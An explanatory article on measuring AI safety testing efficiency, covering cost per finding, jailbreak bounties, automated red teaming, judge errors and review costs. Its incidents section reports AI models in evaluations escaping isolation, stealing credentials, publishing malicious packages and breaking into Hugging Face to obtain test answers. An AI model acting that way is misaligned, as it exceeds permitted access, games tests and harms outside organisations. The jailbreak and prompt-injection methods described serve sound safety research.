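# Measuring the efficiency of AI safety testing: problems found per dollar, hour, token or review minute

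## What a cost-per-finding figure says, and for whom

Safety evaluation of an AI system means testing it to learn how it fails, for example whether a chatbot gives weapons advice to someone who asks cleverly, or whether a model deceives its users when nobody has told it to. Developers test their models before release, government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute run their own tests, and independent researchers continue after release. The work takes money, hours and computing time, and some testers now publish what each failure cost them to find. In July 2026 the research nonprofit FAR.AI estimated in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that an attacker with FAR.AI's tools would spend about $58 to find a reliable way past the safeguards of xAI's Grok 4.5, and more than $14,000 to find one for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, if one exists at all. Whether a high figure is good news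 depends on who is reading it and what kind of test produced it.

### Ways of looking for failures

A fixed benchmark gives every system the same questions. The industry consortium MLCommons has one for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. The benchmark first scores a system on a standard set of questions, then applies widely known attacks and reports how far the score drops. Fixed benchmarks have predictable costs and scores that are easy to compare, but they can only find the kinds of failure their writers thought of.

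Red teaming is more open-ended, with people or programs trying to make the system fail as an adversary would. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a team at the UK institute that got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours. Testers there also sent another model thousands of automated prompts until it failed, so human and automated red teaming overlap in practice. In fully automated red teaming, a program writes the attacks, sends them and scores the replies. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that handled about 120 prompts and replies a minute.

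In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders for each flaw they report. OpenAI's programme, which covers its software, offers base payments of up to $30,000 for a critical flaw in its core products and as much as $172,000, including bonuses, for an exceptional one, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026). Prize contests apply the same idea to model behaviour. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports a $300,000 prize pot for people who jailbreak models from leading companies.

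Automated audits look for misaligned behaviour, such as deception or flattery, that a developer did not intend and that may appear without an attacker. Anthropic launched Petri, an open-source tool for these audits, in October 2025 and has used it on every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. A researcher writes a seed instruction, which briefly describes a situation to test. An "auditor" model then acts out the situation with the model under test, including any simulated tools, and another model scores the transcript. The current version comes with over 170 ready-made seeds, according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*. Because the audit produces scores, somebody has to decide what score counts as a failure before anyone can calculate the cost per failure.

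### The basic terms, with one chatbot

Suppose a parcel company's chatbot should discuss a delivery only with the customer who ordered it, but it reads out the address to a tester who claims to be the customer's flatmate. The tester's report is a *finding*, which is a reported failure that nobody has checked yet. The *vulnerability* is the weakness behind it, which in this case is that the bot believes any claim of identity. A tester who poses as a flatmate, then a courier, then a landlord can file three findings about one vulnerability.

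If 3 of 20 such attempts work, the *attack success rate* is 15%. The *threat model* describes who might cause harm, with what access, skill and budget, and for what purpose. An example is a stranger with a free account, no training and one evening to spare, who wants an ex-partner's new address. Testing for a dishonest employee who can edit the bot's settings would require a different threat model and a different test.

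A person can read twenty replies, but for twenty thousand, testers use a *judge*, a model or rubric that decides automatically whether an output counts as a failure. For the parcel bot, it might check whether each reply contains another customer's data. Judges make mistakes, and these affect the cost figure. Each failure that a judge misses raises the apparent cost of the ones it finds. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind FAR.AI's leaderboard, compared its automatic scoring with human labels. The scoring missed 23.6% of the successful attacks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless replies.

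### The ratio

Two checks stand between a pile of reports and a number worth dividing by. A *confirmed finding* is one that a reviewer or an automatic check has reproduced and judged real. A *distinct finding* is a confirmed one that does not share its underlying cause with another already counted. Then:

yield = distinct findings ÷ cost of the testing

cost per finding = cost of the testing ÷ distinct findings

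Cost per finding can be measured in dollars, hours, reviewer minutes, or tokens, the fragments of text by which providers bill for model use. Suppose the tester spends six hours on the parcel bot and files five findings. A reviewer reproduces four, but three of those come from the identity weakness, which leaves two distinct findings. The yield is one third of a finding per hour, or three hours per finding. Dividing by the five raw reports instead would give 1.2 hours per finding.

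Attack success rate, the more familiar measure, does not show how much effort an attack takes. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) give the example of a tester asking two models for a defamatory article. One complies at once, and the other refuses nine times before complying on the tenth try. With a limit of ten tries, both score 100%, although the second took ten times the effort. They note that computer security has long used the term *work factor* for this missing quantity, the computation an adversary needs to break in. The success rate also counts repeated findings, so a tester who triggers one vulnerability a hundred times records a hundred successes but only one distinct finding.

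### One number, two opposite readings

Say a test reports ten hours per finding. The tester may be slow, or the system may be well defended. A little algebra shows why the ratio cannot settle which. Let *a* be the number of attempts the tester makes per hour, and *q* the share of attempts that produce a new distinct finding. Then

hours per finding = 1 ÷ (*a* × *q*)

A tester who makes ten attempts an hour against a system where one attempt in a hundred works needs ten hours, on average, to find a problem. A tester who makes one attempt every two hours against a system where one in five works also needs ten hours. The published figure is the same for both, although the first system is twenty times harder to break per attempt. Publishing the attempt rate, *a*, as well would help, but it would not isolate the strength of the system's defences, because the success rate per attempt, *q*, depends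 just as much on the tester's skill.

Comparing the same tester on several systems, or several testers on the same system, can separate the two. Timm and colleagues did both. They assembled 1,000 candidate attacks at random from a stock of public techniques, and had one experienced red-teamer assemble 500 more from the same stock. They ran all 1,500 against four models and counted the *universal* jailbreaks, meaning attacks that worked on at least three quarters of the harmful requests in at least one domain, such as chemical weapons or hacking.

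| Model | Random search, 1,000 candidates | Expert-guided, 500 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

In the top row, only the tester changes, and the hit rate rises twelvefold, so it would be badly wrong to treat either cell alone as a property of Grok. Within each column the tester is the same, so the differences come from the models. The hits are working attacks, many of which share ingredients, so they overstate the number of distinct findings.

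Even that second comparison depends partly on the tester. Attacks succeeded against Grok 3.5 times as often as against Gemini under random search, but only 1.7 times as often under expert guidance, so the change of tester altered the size of the gap but not the order of the models. Timm and colleagues also found that the success rates of the two approaches were closely correlated across models and domains (a rank correlation of 0.93), and concluded that the expert was exploiting the same weaknesses more intensively. That is decent support for using such figures to rank systems, but it rests on ten combinations of model and domain and on two testers that drew from the same set of techniques. A tester with different techniques might produce a different order.

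### Four uses

People put the figure to four uses, and the two readings matter differently in each.

**Choosing between test methods** requires a figure that measures the tester, so the system being tested has to stay fixed. Wei and colleagues compared methods on one model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. With the same number of queries, their program found 47 validated vulnerabilities, three human experts found 12, and an earlier automated method found 23. In this kind of comparison, a low cost per finding counts in a method's favour. However, only the number of queries was matched, and a query that an expert has thought about for ten minutes does not cost the same as one from a program. Wei and colleagues put their program's cost at about $12.50 per vulnerability, which covers computing and model access but not the people who built it. The ranking also comes from a single model, so it is weak evidence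 for choosing a method to test another.

**Dividing a budget** requires the combined figure for this team on this system, because that is the pairing the money will fund. The most useful version is the marginal cost, meaning the cost of the *next* distinct finding, since the team may already have found the cheap ones. A high figure may mean that the system's defences are good, in which case the manager can reasonably move the money elsewhere. It may also mean that the team lacks an expert it needs, such as a chemist, and moving the money would leave that gap unfilled. Cost also can't settle the division alone. *When Success Rates Mislead*, from Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, recommends spending on evaluation in proportion to the damage that misuse could do. A category where findings are expensive may therefore deserve most of the money if misuse would do severe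 damage.

**Tracking the strength of safeguards** requires the opposite reading, in which the figure describes the system, so the tester must stay fixed. A high cost per finding is then a sign of strong safeguards. FAR.AI reads its own figure this way ("A higher price means a better-defended model"), and the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* does the same with the hours its experts need to break a system. The method can also show how safeguards change within a single product line. When Timm and colleagues ran the same attacks on Grok 4.3 and its successor Grok 4.5, the number of expert-guided jailbreaks for biology fell from ten to none, while safeguards in the other four domains stayed as weak as before or got weaker.

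A fixed tester becomes less effective over time because providers patch the exact attacks that circulate publicly, as Timm and colleagues note. FAR.AI rightly gave the companies an unredacted copy of its report before publication, so a later run of the same attacks would partly measure how the companies had responded to the report. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite work on 12 published defences whose reported failure rates were near zero. Attackers who adapted to each defence got through more than 90% of the time. The cost of breaking those defences had looked high because the original testers had not adapted their attacks.

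**Estimating what an attacker would pay** also requires reading the figure as a measure of the system, and the tester must resemble the attacker. This second condition is hard to meet. Irregular points out that a skilled group with its own tools may pay less than the evaluator did. An amateur who cannot rebuild the evaluator's software will pay more. Timm and colleagues claim only to compare relative difficulty for attackers without FAR.AI's toolkit, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* warns that the dollar figures are not market prices.

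The figure's usefulness also depends on whether the attacker cares about cost. Irregular's own measure is expected cost per success, which it thinks suits criminals who try many targets, can retry freely and need only an occasional win. For a state agency targeting one particular live system, a single failed attempt may alert the defenders and close the route. The agency therefore cares about its chance of success in the first few tries, and an average cost is a poor guide to that.

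Bounty payments aren't a reliable guide to what a flaw would cost an attacker, because the sponsor sets them. When OpenAI raised its rewards, the midpoints of the ranges for medium, high and critical findings more than quadrupled on average. It also promised to top up bounties from the previous 30 days that would have earned more under the new scale. This made flaws that had already been reported more expensive, with no change in the software or in the people searching it.

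### Testing AI, and testing software with AI

Much of the available cost data comes from a related activity, using AI agents to look for flaws in ordinary software. (An agent is a model that can use tools and take many steps by itself.) For example, Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* reports that agents solved 9 of 10 challenges, and gives an approximate cost for each one solved. OpenAI engineers also use the company's models to find and reproduce flaws in its own products. Cost per finding is calculated the same way as in red teaming a chatbot, but here the AI is the tester and the software is the system under test.

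So a falling cost per finding means something different there. When agents can break into websites for less money, the agents have become more capable or the models have become cheaper to run. The lower cost doesn't show whether those agents would refuse a criminal's request, or how much work it would take to talk them into helping, because a capable agent can find flaws at the same cost whether it is well or badly safeguarded.

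Cost figures are easier to find in software partly because success is easier to establish. Irregular hid "flags" in its challenges, short pieces of text that an agent can obtain only by breaking in, so it was clear whether a run had succeeded. Deciding whether a chatbot's answer is harmful usually requires a judge, and judges make errors. Even in software, cost accounting is far from universal. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) complain in *Beyond Success Rate* that evaluations of security agents commonly measure peak attacking ability under generous budgets. They also found that a larger reasoning budget did not improve the defensive work of investigating alerts in the way that it improved attacking, so a cost curve for one task may not apply to another, let alone to the behaviour of a model. Software results can suggest how to count costs and where returns might diminish, but they can't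 establish what a finding about an AI system's safety costs.

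## Counting the cost: money, working hours, tokens and review time

Software testing offers a template for the cost half of the ratio. In fuzzing, a program feeds a piece of software huge numbers of random or malformed inputs and records which ones break it. In Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve*, the bill has a one-time cost for setting up, a cost for each input tried, and a cost for each bug found, because somebody has to sort, file and fix it. With *C* for the set-up, *X* for each of *N* inputs and *Y* for each of *U* bugs,

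cost of fuzzing = *C* + (*X* × *N*) + (*Y* × *U*)

Judging a chatbot's reply can take more resources than provoking it. The list of expenses for an AI system is therefore slightly longer, with entries for checking that are separate from those for repair.

### The lines of the ledger

Fixed costs come before the first test. Engineers build or adapt the harness, the software that runs the tests, gives the model its tools and records the results. Somebody also writes the test questions and the rubrics for marking the answers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe this work for a bug bounty on Anthropic's classifiers, filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs for help with weapons. They set ten questions, had a model without safeguards answer them, and used its answers to generate a marking scheme for each question. The cost of access to the system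 is easy to miss when the developer provides it. Under Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), accepted testers get free use of a copy of the company's most advanced model, so their spending looks lower than that of an outside team that pays for every query.

Running costs rise with the amount of testing. They include tokens for the system under test and for any model that writes the attacks, the testers' working hours, and bounties. Checking costs rise with the number of reports, true or false. They cover calls to the judge model and the minutes people spend reading what it flagged.

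Repairs take more resources as the number of distinct weaknesses grows, and with an AI system they may never end. After the bounty, Sharma and colleagues built improved classifiers that increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7% and the share of ordinary traffic it refused by 0.38 percentage points. The prototype that the bounty hunters attacked had refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Classifiers like these block a whole class of attacks, so their overhead should not be assigned to any single finding, but counting only the engineers' time would leave most of it out.

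To add the lines up, multiply each by its price:

dollar cost = (fixed costs ÷ rounds of testing that share them) + (tokens × price per token) + (tester hours × hourly rate) + bounties + (judge calls × price per call) + (review minutes × rate per minute) + (distinct findings × average repair cost)

The cost formula has no separate term for queries because the token cost already includes them. If testers work for a bounty, the sponsor counts their hours at a rate of zero, although the testers would still put a value on their own time.

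In the parcel company example, six hours of testing the chatbot led to five reports and two distinct findings. Suppose the set-up cost $600 and will serve three rounds, the tester earns $60 an hour, the tokens cost $4, and a reviewer paid $90 an hour spends one hour on the five reports. The round costs $200 + $360 + $4 + $90 = $654, or $327 per finding. Including repairs at $800 per finding would raise that to $1,127. Counting only tokens would give $2 per finding.

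### Which lines each use needs

None of those totals is wrong in itself, because the four uses of the figure call for different lines.

| Ledger line | Choosing a test method | Dividing a budget | Tracking safeguards | Estimating an attacker's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harness, questions, rubrics | Yes, spread over the expected rounds | Only if not yet paid for | No, but keep them the same | Only tools the attacker would have to build |
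| Access and tokens | Yes | Yes | Yes, at constant prices | Yes, at the attacker's prices |
| Testers' hours | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, adjusted for skill |
| Bounties | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Judge calls and review | Yes | Yes | No | Replace with the attacker's own checking |
| Repair | No | Yes | No | No |

Set-up costs belong in a choice between methods when the team has built neither. A manager who is dividing next quarter's budget has already paid for the harness, and that money is gone whichever way the decision falls. Microsoft's rule for when to stop fuzzing follows the same logic. If the next bug will take Δ*N* more inputs to find, keep going while

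(*X* × Δ*N*) + *Y* < *q* × *T*

where *T* is the cost of responding to a vulnerability that outsiders have found, and *q* is the chance that they will find it. The set-up cost *C* has dropped out, while the cost of managing and fixing the bug, *Y*, remains. The rule needs care with AI systems, because *T* is the vendor's own expense. If a chatbot gives a stalker somebody's address, most of the damage falls on a person who appears nowhere in the vendor's accounts, and a company that applied the rule literally would stop testing too early.

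A comparison of methods can leave out repair, because a given weakness costs the same to fix whoever found it. Checking is less simple, because an attacker doesn't need the tester's judge but still needs to know whether an answer is any good. In a public jailbreak challenge in February 2025, participants got this information immediately from an automatic grader. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's post about the challenge and the bounty before it, explains that a real attacker would have to try the instructions out, which is far slower and harder. An estimate of an attack's cost that covers only finding a working prompt is therefore too low.

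### What each unit leaves out

Many teams skip the conversion and report only one unit, usually the one their software already logs. The choice can change which method looks most efficient. *ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents would obey hostile instructions hidden in the material they read. It used four models as attackers and two sets of test environments, AgentDojo and AgentDyn, and reported both tokens and dollars per vulnerability.

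| Attacking model | AgentDojo, tokens | AgentDojo, dollars | AgentDyn, tokens | AgentDyn, dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 135,217 | $0.51 | 533,333 | $2.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 193,673 | $0.23 | 568,621 | $0.68 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 274,839 | $0.69 | 500,323 | $1.25 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 279,688 | $0.34 | 679,167 | $0.82 |

On AgentDojo, Gemini 3.7 Flash used the fewest tokens and DeepSeek V4 Flash the most, but GPT-5.6 Luna cost the least in dollars, followed by DeepSeek and then Gemini. On AgentDyn, Gemini used fewer tokens than Luna but cost almost three times as much.

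The reversal comes from differences in price per token. Dividing dollars by tokens gives about $3.75 per million tokens for Gemini 3.7 Flash, $2.50 for Flash-Lite and $1.20 for each of the other two, in both sets of environments. The dollar columns are effectively the token columns multiplied by one price per model, so a new price list could change how the models rank on dollars without any change in the testing. Token counts aren't directly comparable between developers either, because their models split text into tokens differently. The dollar columns also cover only tokens and leave out the cost of building the system and reading its reports.

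Counting hours ignores differences in skill. Participants in Sharma and colleagues' bounty ranged from university professors and experienced red-teaming contractors to motivated newcomers, and an hour from any of them counts the same. Review minutes have the same weakness. A chemist may settle in one minute what a generalist would get wrong in ten, but the log will record only that the chemist took less time.

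A query count doesn't show how much thought went into each query. Participants in Anthropic's public challenge averaged about 44 seconds per exchange with the model, based on the company's totals of about 300,000 chat interactions and 3,700 hours. At that rate, 1,000 queries would take them about twelve hours, while Wei and colleagues' program, at two exchanges a second, would finish in about eight minutes. Whether it is fair to compare them at equal query counts depends on which resource is scarce. If the provider limits queries, matching on queries is reasonable, but a manager who has to pay testers would want to match on money.

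### Where an agent's tokens go

A total also doesn't show which part of the work to make more efficient. *Where Do the Tokens Go?* (Lu and Chen, 2026) broke a total down by stage of work, using CyberGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to construct an input that crashes a real open-source program. The study recorded 200 attempts, in which four agents each tackled ten tasks unaided and then with each of four add-ons that other researchers had designed to improve efficiency.

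The attempts used 776.6 million tokens. Finding and understanding the relevant code took 43.1% of them, and identifying the weakness and how to trigger it took 17.3%. Auxiliary models, which some add-ons use to compress the agent's history or suggest where to look, took 7.0%. The remaining third went mostly on planning, setting up, building and running the test inputs, and recovering from failed commands. An agent that forgets code it has read has to use more tokens to read it again. Lu and Chen built a tool that saves an agent's working notes about the code. On 20 further tasks, it cut the total cost by 18.0% for one agent and 23.7% for another with no loss of success. They ran each task only once per set-up, so some of that saving may be due to chance.

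The split between reading and reasoning is imprecise because it depends on how steps are labelled. Lu and Chen's first automatic labels put reading at 55.8% and reasoning at 4.8%. A review then found that many steps labelled as general reading were tests of a specific hypothesis, and moving them to reasoning produced the published shares. The combined share hardly changed from about 60%, so it is safer to rely on. The share for reading also varies between agents; it was 60.3% for one and 39.7% for another. These shares probably do not apply to attacks on chatbots, where the tester has no source code to read.

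The dollar figures from the same study are more widely useful because they include failed attempts. Three of the four agents ran on the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at the same prices. Unaided, OpenCode solved all ten tasks for $8.58 ($0.86 per success), EnIGMA solved five for $21.06 ($4.21 per success), and Cybench solved five for $49.34 ($9.87 per success). With the model and prices fixed, the elevenfold gap in cost per success between OpenCode and Cybench comes from the harness, with some contribution from chance.

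Counting only the main model's cost can make an add-on appear to save money when it raises the total bill. With the agent Codex, the add-on Revelio cut the main model's cost by 39%, but its own preprocessing pushed the total up by 15%, from $21.43 to $24.75. The time for all ten tasks fell from 3.6 hours to 50 minutes, and the number solved rose from eight to ten, so Revelio cost more per task but less per success. Even Lu and Chen's fuller totals cover only model use. They exclude the computing that checks the results and the cost of developing the system.

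### What bounties leave out

A company that pays by results gets many hours of work it doesn't pay for. Anthropic's first classifier programme had 183 active participants over two months and offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many of the ten questions the report answered. Sharma and colleagues estimated the hours worked from usage logs, calibrated against hours that participants reported in a survey. Their central estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417, but they warned that the self-reported hours may have made it too high. The public summary gives a more cautious figure of over 3,000 hours.

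Participants filed 113 reports, and none contained a universal jailbreak, meaning one that worked on all ten questions. Anthropic paid out $95,000, almost all of it for partial successes and nearly $3,000 for survey answers. That comes to about $20 an hour at the central estimate of 4,720 hours, with a range of $13 to $29 across the interval for hours worked. At an assumed contractor's rate of $100 an hour, those hours would have cost $472,000, about five times the payout. The cost per universal jailbreak is undefined because no report contained one.

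The public challenge that followed did produce findings, but the cost per finding depends on which findings and payments are counted. Anthropic invited anyone to get past an improved version of the classifiers on eight questions. Two days in, it offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Four entrants passed, and Anthropic later decided to reward them all, which raised the total from $30,000 to $55,000. That is an average of $13,750 per successful entrant. Anthropic judged only one of the four jailbreaks to be clearly universal, so a universal jailbreak cost $20,000 if only the prize for it is counted, or $55,000 if all the payments are.

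The number of working hours also depends on who is counted. Anthropic's figure of 3,700 hours covers only the 339 participants who passed at least one question. All 13,960 people who tried the system spent more than 10,000 hours on it, so the smaller figure leaves out nearly two-thirds of the time, all of it spent by people who passed no questions. At $50 an hour, the two totals would be worth $185,000 and more than $500,000.

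Either figure is defensible. Many of the 13,960 were presumably curious visitors who typed a few messages and left, and counting them as failed attackers would exaggerate the strength of the defences. But leaving out everyone who failed at the first question also excludes people who tried seriously but were bad at it, and an estimate of the effort an attack takes should include them. It is best to publish both totals and the rule that separates them, as Anthropic did.

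One of the winners praised the challenge's "high return on investment" in HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. HackerOne was Anthropic's partner in the challenge and has an interest in more of them. The claim is believable for the sponsor, since $55,000 bought thousands of hours of attacks and at least one serious finding. It is much less believable for the participants as a group, because all but four teams were paid nothing. Under a bounty, testers aren't paid for failed attempts. If a company later hired the same people by the hour, it would pay for those attempts too, and its cost per finding would rise steeply for no technical reason.

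### A human campaign against an automated one

Fixed and running costs matter most when a team decides whether to automate. Suppose a human campaign costs $5,000 to set up and $20,000 for each round of testing. An automated one costs $40,000 to build and $500 a round. After *n* rounds the totals are

human: $5,000 + ($20,000 × *n*)

automated: $40,000 + ($500 × *n*)

The two campaigns cost the same when *n* = 35,000 ÷ 19,500, which is about 1.8. So the human campaign is cheaper for a single round, and the automated one is cheaper for two or more.

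That leaves out the cost of review. Suppose the human testers file 30 reports a round and a reviewer paid $60 an hour spends 20 minutes on each, which adds $600. The program flags 2,000 transcripts a round, and reviewing them at six minutes each adds $12,000.

| Rounds | Human | Automated | Human, with review | Automated, with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $25,000 | $40,500 | $25,600 | $52,500 |
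| 2 | $45,000 | $41,000 | $46,200 | $65,000 |
| 3 | $65,000 | $41,500 | $66,800 | $77,500 |
| 4 | $85,000 | $42,000 | $87,400 | $90,000 |
| 5 | $105,000 | $42,500 | $108,000 | $102,500 |

When review is counted, the automated campaign doesn't become cheaper than the human one until the fifth round. If the program flagged 3,350 or more transcripts per round, it would never become cheaper, because each round would cost at least as much as a human one. A reliable judge that reduced the number of transcripts people had to read could be worth more than a cheaper attacking model, though the team would also need to know what the judge discarded.

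The table compares spending, but the two campaigns may find different numbers of problems. Suppose people find ten distinct problems a round and the program finds five. Even without review, the automated campaign would cost less per finding only from the fourth round, at $2,100 against $2,125 for the manual campaign. The example also assumes that every round is as productive as the last and that the program needs no upkeep. Real programs need upkeep because providers patch known attacks and new model versions can break the harness. A team that expects to rebuild half of its software each year should treat that half as a running cost.

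### Harm to outsiders

All the costs described so far fall on people who agreed to take part in the test, but in 2026 several tests of AI agents also imposed costs on organisations that had not agreed.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers three cases from tests of its models' hacking ability. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, which supplied the test environment, had left a connection open. In the most serious case, four runs took credentials from a real company and got into a database holding several hundred rows of its production data. In another, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, including one belonging to a security company. In the third, a model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

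OpenAI's models caused a larger incident in July 2026. During an internal evaluation, they escaped an environment that OpenAI had built to isolate them from the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, to get the test answers. They also entered four accounts on other services, according to OpenAI (2026). Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists unauthorised access to some of its internal datasets and to several credentials that its services used.

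Neither Anthropic's report nor OpenAI's gives a dollar figure for the harm, but both describe expensive consequences. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and stopped all its cyber evaluations. Reuters reported that it kept external cyber evaluations of unreleased models paused for "several weeks". OpenAI brought in the security firm CrowdStrike, asked two research organisations for an independent assessment, and imposed controls that it said would slow its research. It also paused some of its training for two weeks (Forlini, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). Hugging Face and the other victims also had to investigate and clean up, and no cost-per-finding figure includes their hours.

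Some of the later spending has more than one cause. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams and paused work on new features. Fortune (2026) dates the start of those moves to April, months before Anthropic discovered the incidents, so not all of that work should be attributed to the incidents.

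Including even a rough estimate of the harm from incidents could change the calculated cost of testing. Three incidents in 141,006 runs is one in about 47,000. If each had cost everyone involved a total of $500,000, an illustrative figure, the expected harm would be about $10.60 per run. Model bills for the unaided agents in Lu and Chen's study were between $0.86 and $4.93 per run, so on that assumption the unreported cost of incidents would be larger than the model bill that testers usually publish. The incident rate applies only to tests like Anthropic's, in which capable agents had tools and a possible route to the internet. A test that only exchanges messages with a chatbot carries far less of this risk.

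Anthropic named several precautions that might have prevented its incidents or made them less likely, including checking every route to the internet before testing, monitoring the logs live and reading transcripts more closely. The first is a fixed cost and the other two are running or checking costs, so a team that skips them will report a lower cost per finding but leave outsiders bearing the risk. Isolation won't work for every test, because some need a live connection. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) also covers a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, in which testers deliberately gave the model internet access and it took unauthorised actions there. Testers who publish a cost per finding should therefore state what containment they paid for and list any incidents beside the figure, since averaging a rare, large loss into a price per run would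 hide who bore it.

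## Counting findings: confirmation, duplicates and severity

After totaling the resources it used, a team has to divide them by its number of findings, which is easier to inflate than the total. An automated run produces *flags*, outputs that a judge has marked as possible failures. The team must make several decisions to get from flags to a count of distinct findings, and it can get each of them wrong.

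| Stage | Decision | Who usually decides | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging | Might this output be a failure? | A judge model or rubric | Flags harmless outputs, discards real failures |
| Review | Is it a failure under the rules of the test? | A person, often a specialist | Draws the line differently from the next reviewer |
| Reproduction | Does it happen again? | A program that reruns the attempt | Dismisses an intermittent failure as a fluke |
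| Merging | Is it a new problem? | A person who knows the system | Counts one problem several times, or several as one |
| Grading | How bad is it? | The reviewer or the system's owner | Grades too high or too low |

Suppose an automated run costs $300 in tokens and flags 500 transcripts. A reviewer paid $100 an hour spends six minutes on each, which takes 50 hours and costs $5,000. Twenty flags turn out to be real, and they come from 8 distinct problems.

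| Divide by | Tokens only | Tokens and review |
|---|---|---|
| 500 flags | $0.60 | $10.60 |
| 20 confirmed findings | $15.00 | $265.00 |
| 8 distinct findings | $37.50 | $662.50 |

The full cost is about $663 per distinct finding, although a team could report $0.60 as its headline figure. Review accounts for 94% of the full cost, so halving the reading time would save $313 per distinct finding, compared with $19 from halving the price of tokens.

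### How many flags are real

The reviewer in the example spends 48 of the 50 hours on flags that come to nothing. How much time a judge wastes in this way depends on three quantities. The *base rate*, *b*, is the share of all outputs that are real failures. The judge's *sensitivity*, *s*, is the share of those failures that it flags, and its *false-alarm rate*, *f*, is the share of harmless outputs that it flags. Then

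share of flags that are real = (*b* × *s*) ÷ [(*b* × *s*) + ((1 − *b*) × *f*)]

The automatic scoring in Timm and colleagues' leaderboard report has an *s* of 0.764 and an *f* of 0.023. With those values, the formula's result varies greatly with the base rate.

| Base rate | Share of flags that are real | Flags to review per real failure |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 1.0 |
| 10% | 79% | 1.3 |
| 1% | 25% | 4.0 |
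| 0.1% | 3% | 31 |

The judge is the same in every row. As a system gets safer, testers have fewer failures to find and spend more time reviewing each one. A rising cost per finding therefore overstates how much harder the system has become to break, unless the team reports review time separately.

Given about 21,000 transcripts containing 26 failures, this judge would produce the result in the worked example, where 4% of flags were real, and would miss six of the failures. Searching the unflagged transcripts for those six is impractical, because only about one in 3,300 is a failure and reading that many would cost $33,000. Testing the judge on transcripts that people have already labelled, and that contain many failures, is much cheaper. But people may have picked obvious failures for the labelled set, which would make the judge look more sensitive than it is.

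A single accuracy figure can't replace *s* and *f*. Wei and colleagues report 89% accuracy for the detector in their automated red-teaming program. They set its thresholds on 500 annotated examples, balanced across vulnerability types and harmless replies. If the detector is right 89% of the time on both failures and harmless replies, then in a run where 1% of outputs are failures, fewer than 8% of the outputs it flags would be failures. A judge that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate on the same run.

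They also give accuracies between 76% and 92% for versions of the program with parts removed, but their tables disagree. Without the step that rewrites promising prompts, the program finds 42 vulnerabilities at 76% accuracy in one table and 35 at 88% in another, so the accuracies are a poor guide to what each part of the detector contributes.

A team can also make its judge stricter. Suppose a stricter setting flags 100 transcripts instead of 500, and the real ones among them come from seven distinct problems instead of eight. The total cost falls to $1,300, or $186 per distinct finding. That may be a great improvement, unless the missed problem was the most severe of the eight.

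### Failures that come and go

A language model's replies to the same prompt vary, so an attack that worked once may fail on the next try. In *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025) measured this by generating 384 attacks and running each one 50 times, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as attacker, target and judge. Most of the attacks had success rates near zero, while others succeeded much more often. A single try can therefore make a weak attack look strong or a strong one look weak.

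If an attack succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that it fails in all of *k* reruns is (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. For an attack that works one time in ten, one rerun would fail to reproduce it 90% of the time, ten reruns 35%, and fifty reruns 0.5%. A team that discards everything it can't reproduce on the second try will therefore lose most of its intermittent failures, though an attacker who can retry freely could still trigger them.

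More reruns can also "confirm" failures that never happened. A judge with a 2.3% false-alarm rate has a 69% chance of flagging at least one of 50 harmless replies, if its errors are independent. Often they won't be independent, since a judge that misreads one reply may well misread similar ones. So the confirmation rule should either require a success rate well above the judge's false-alarm rate or have a person read one of the reproduced failures. The team should also publish the number of reruns and the threshold, because both affect the count.

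### What reviewers decide, and how long it takes

The best public record of review work comes from software. Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, regularly publishes what happens to the security reports the project receives. In *curl bug-bounty stats*, he counted 477 bug-bounty reports, of which about 15% were vulnerabilities, 19% were ordinary bugs and 65% were neither.

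Then people began to generate reports with AI. According to *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025), only about 5% of the reports submitted in 2025 had proved genuine by July. Each report occupied three or four members of the security team for perhaps 30 minutes, and sometimes up to three hours. At the low end of both ranges, a report took 1.5 person-hours to review. With one genuine report in twenty, that makes 30 hours per vulnerability, or $3,000 at $100 an hour. The bounty had paid a little over $90,000 for 81 vulnerabilities since 2019, about $1,100 each, so even this low estimate of the review cost is well above the average payment.

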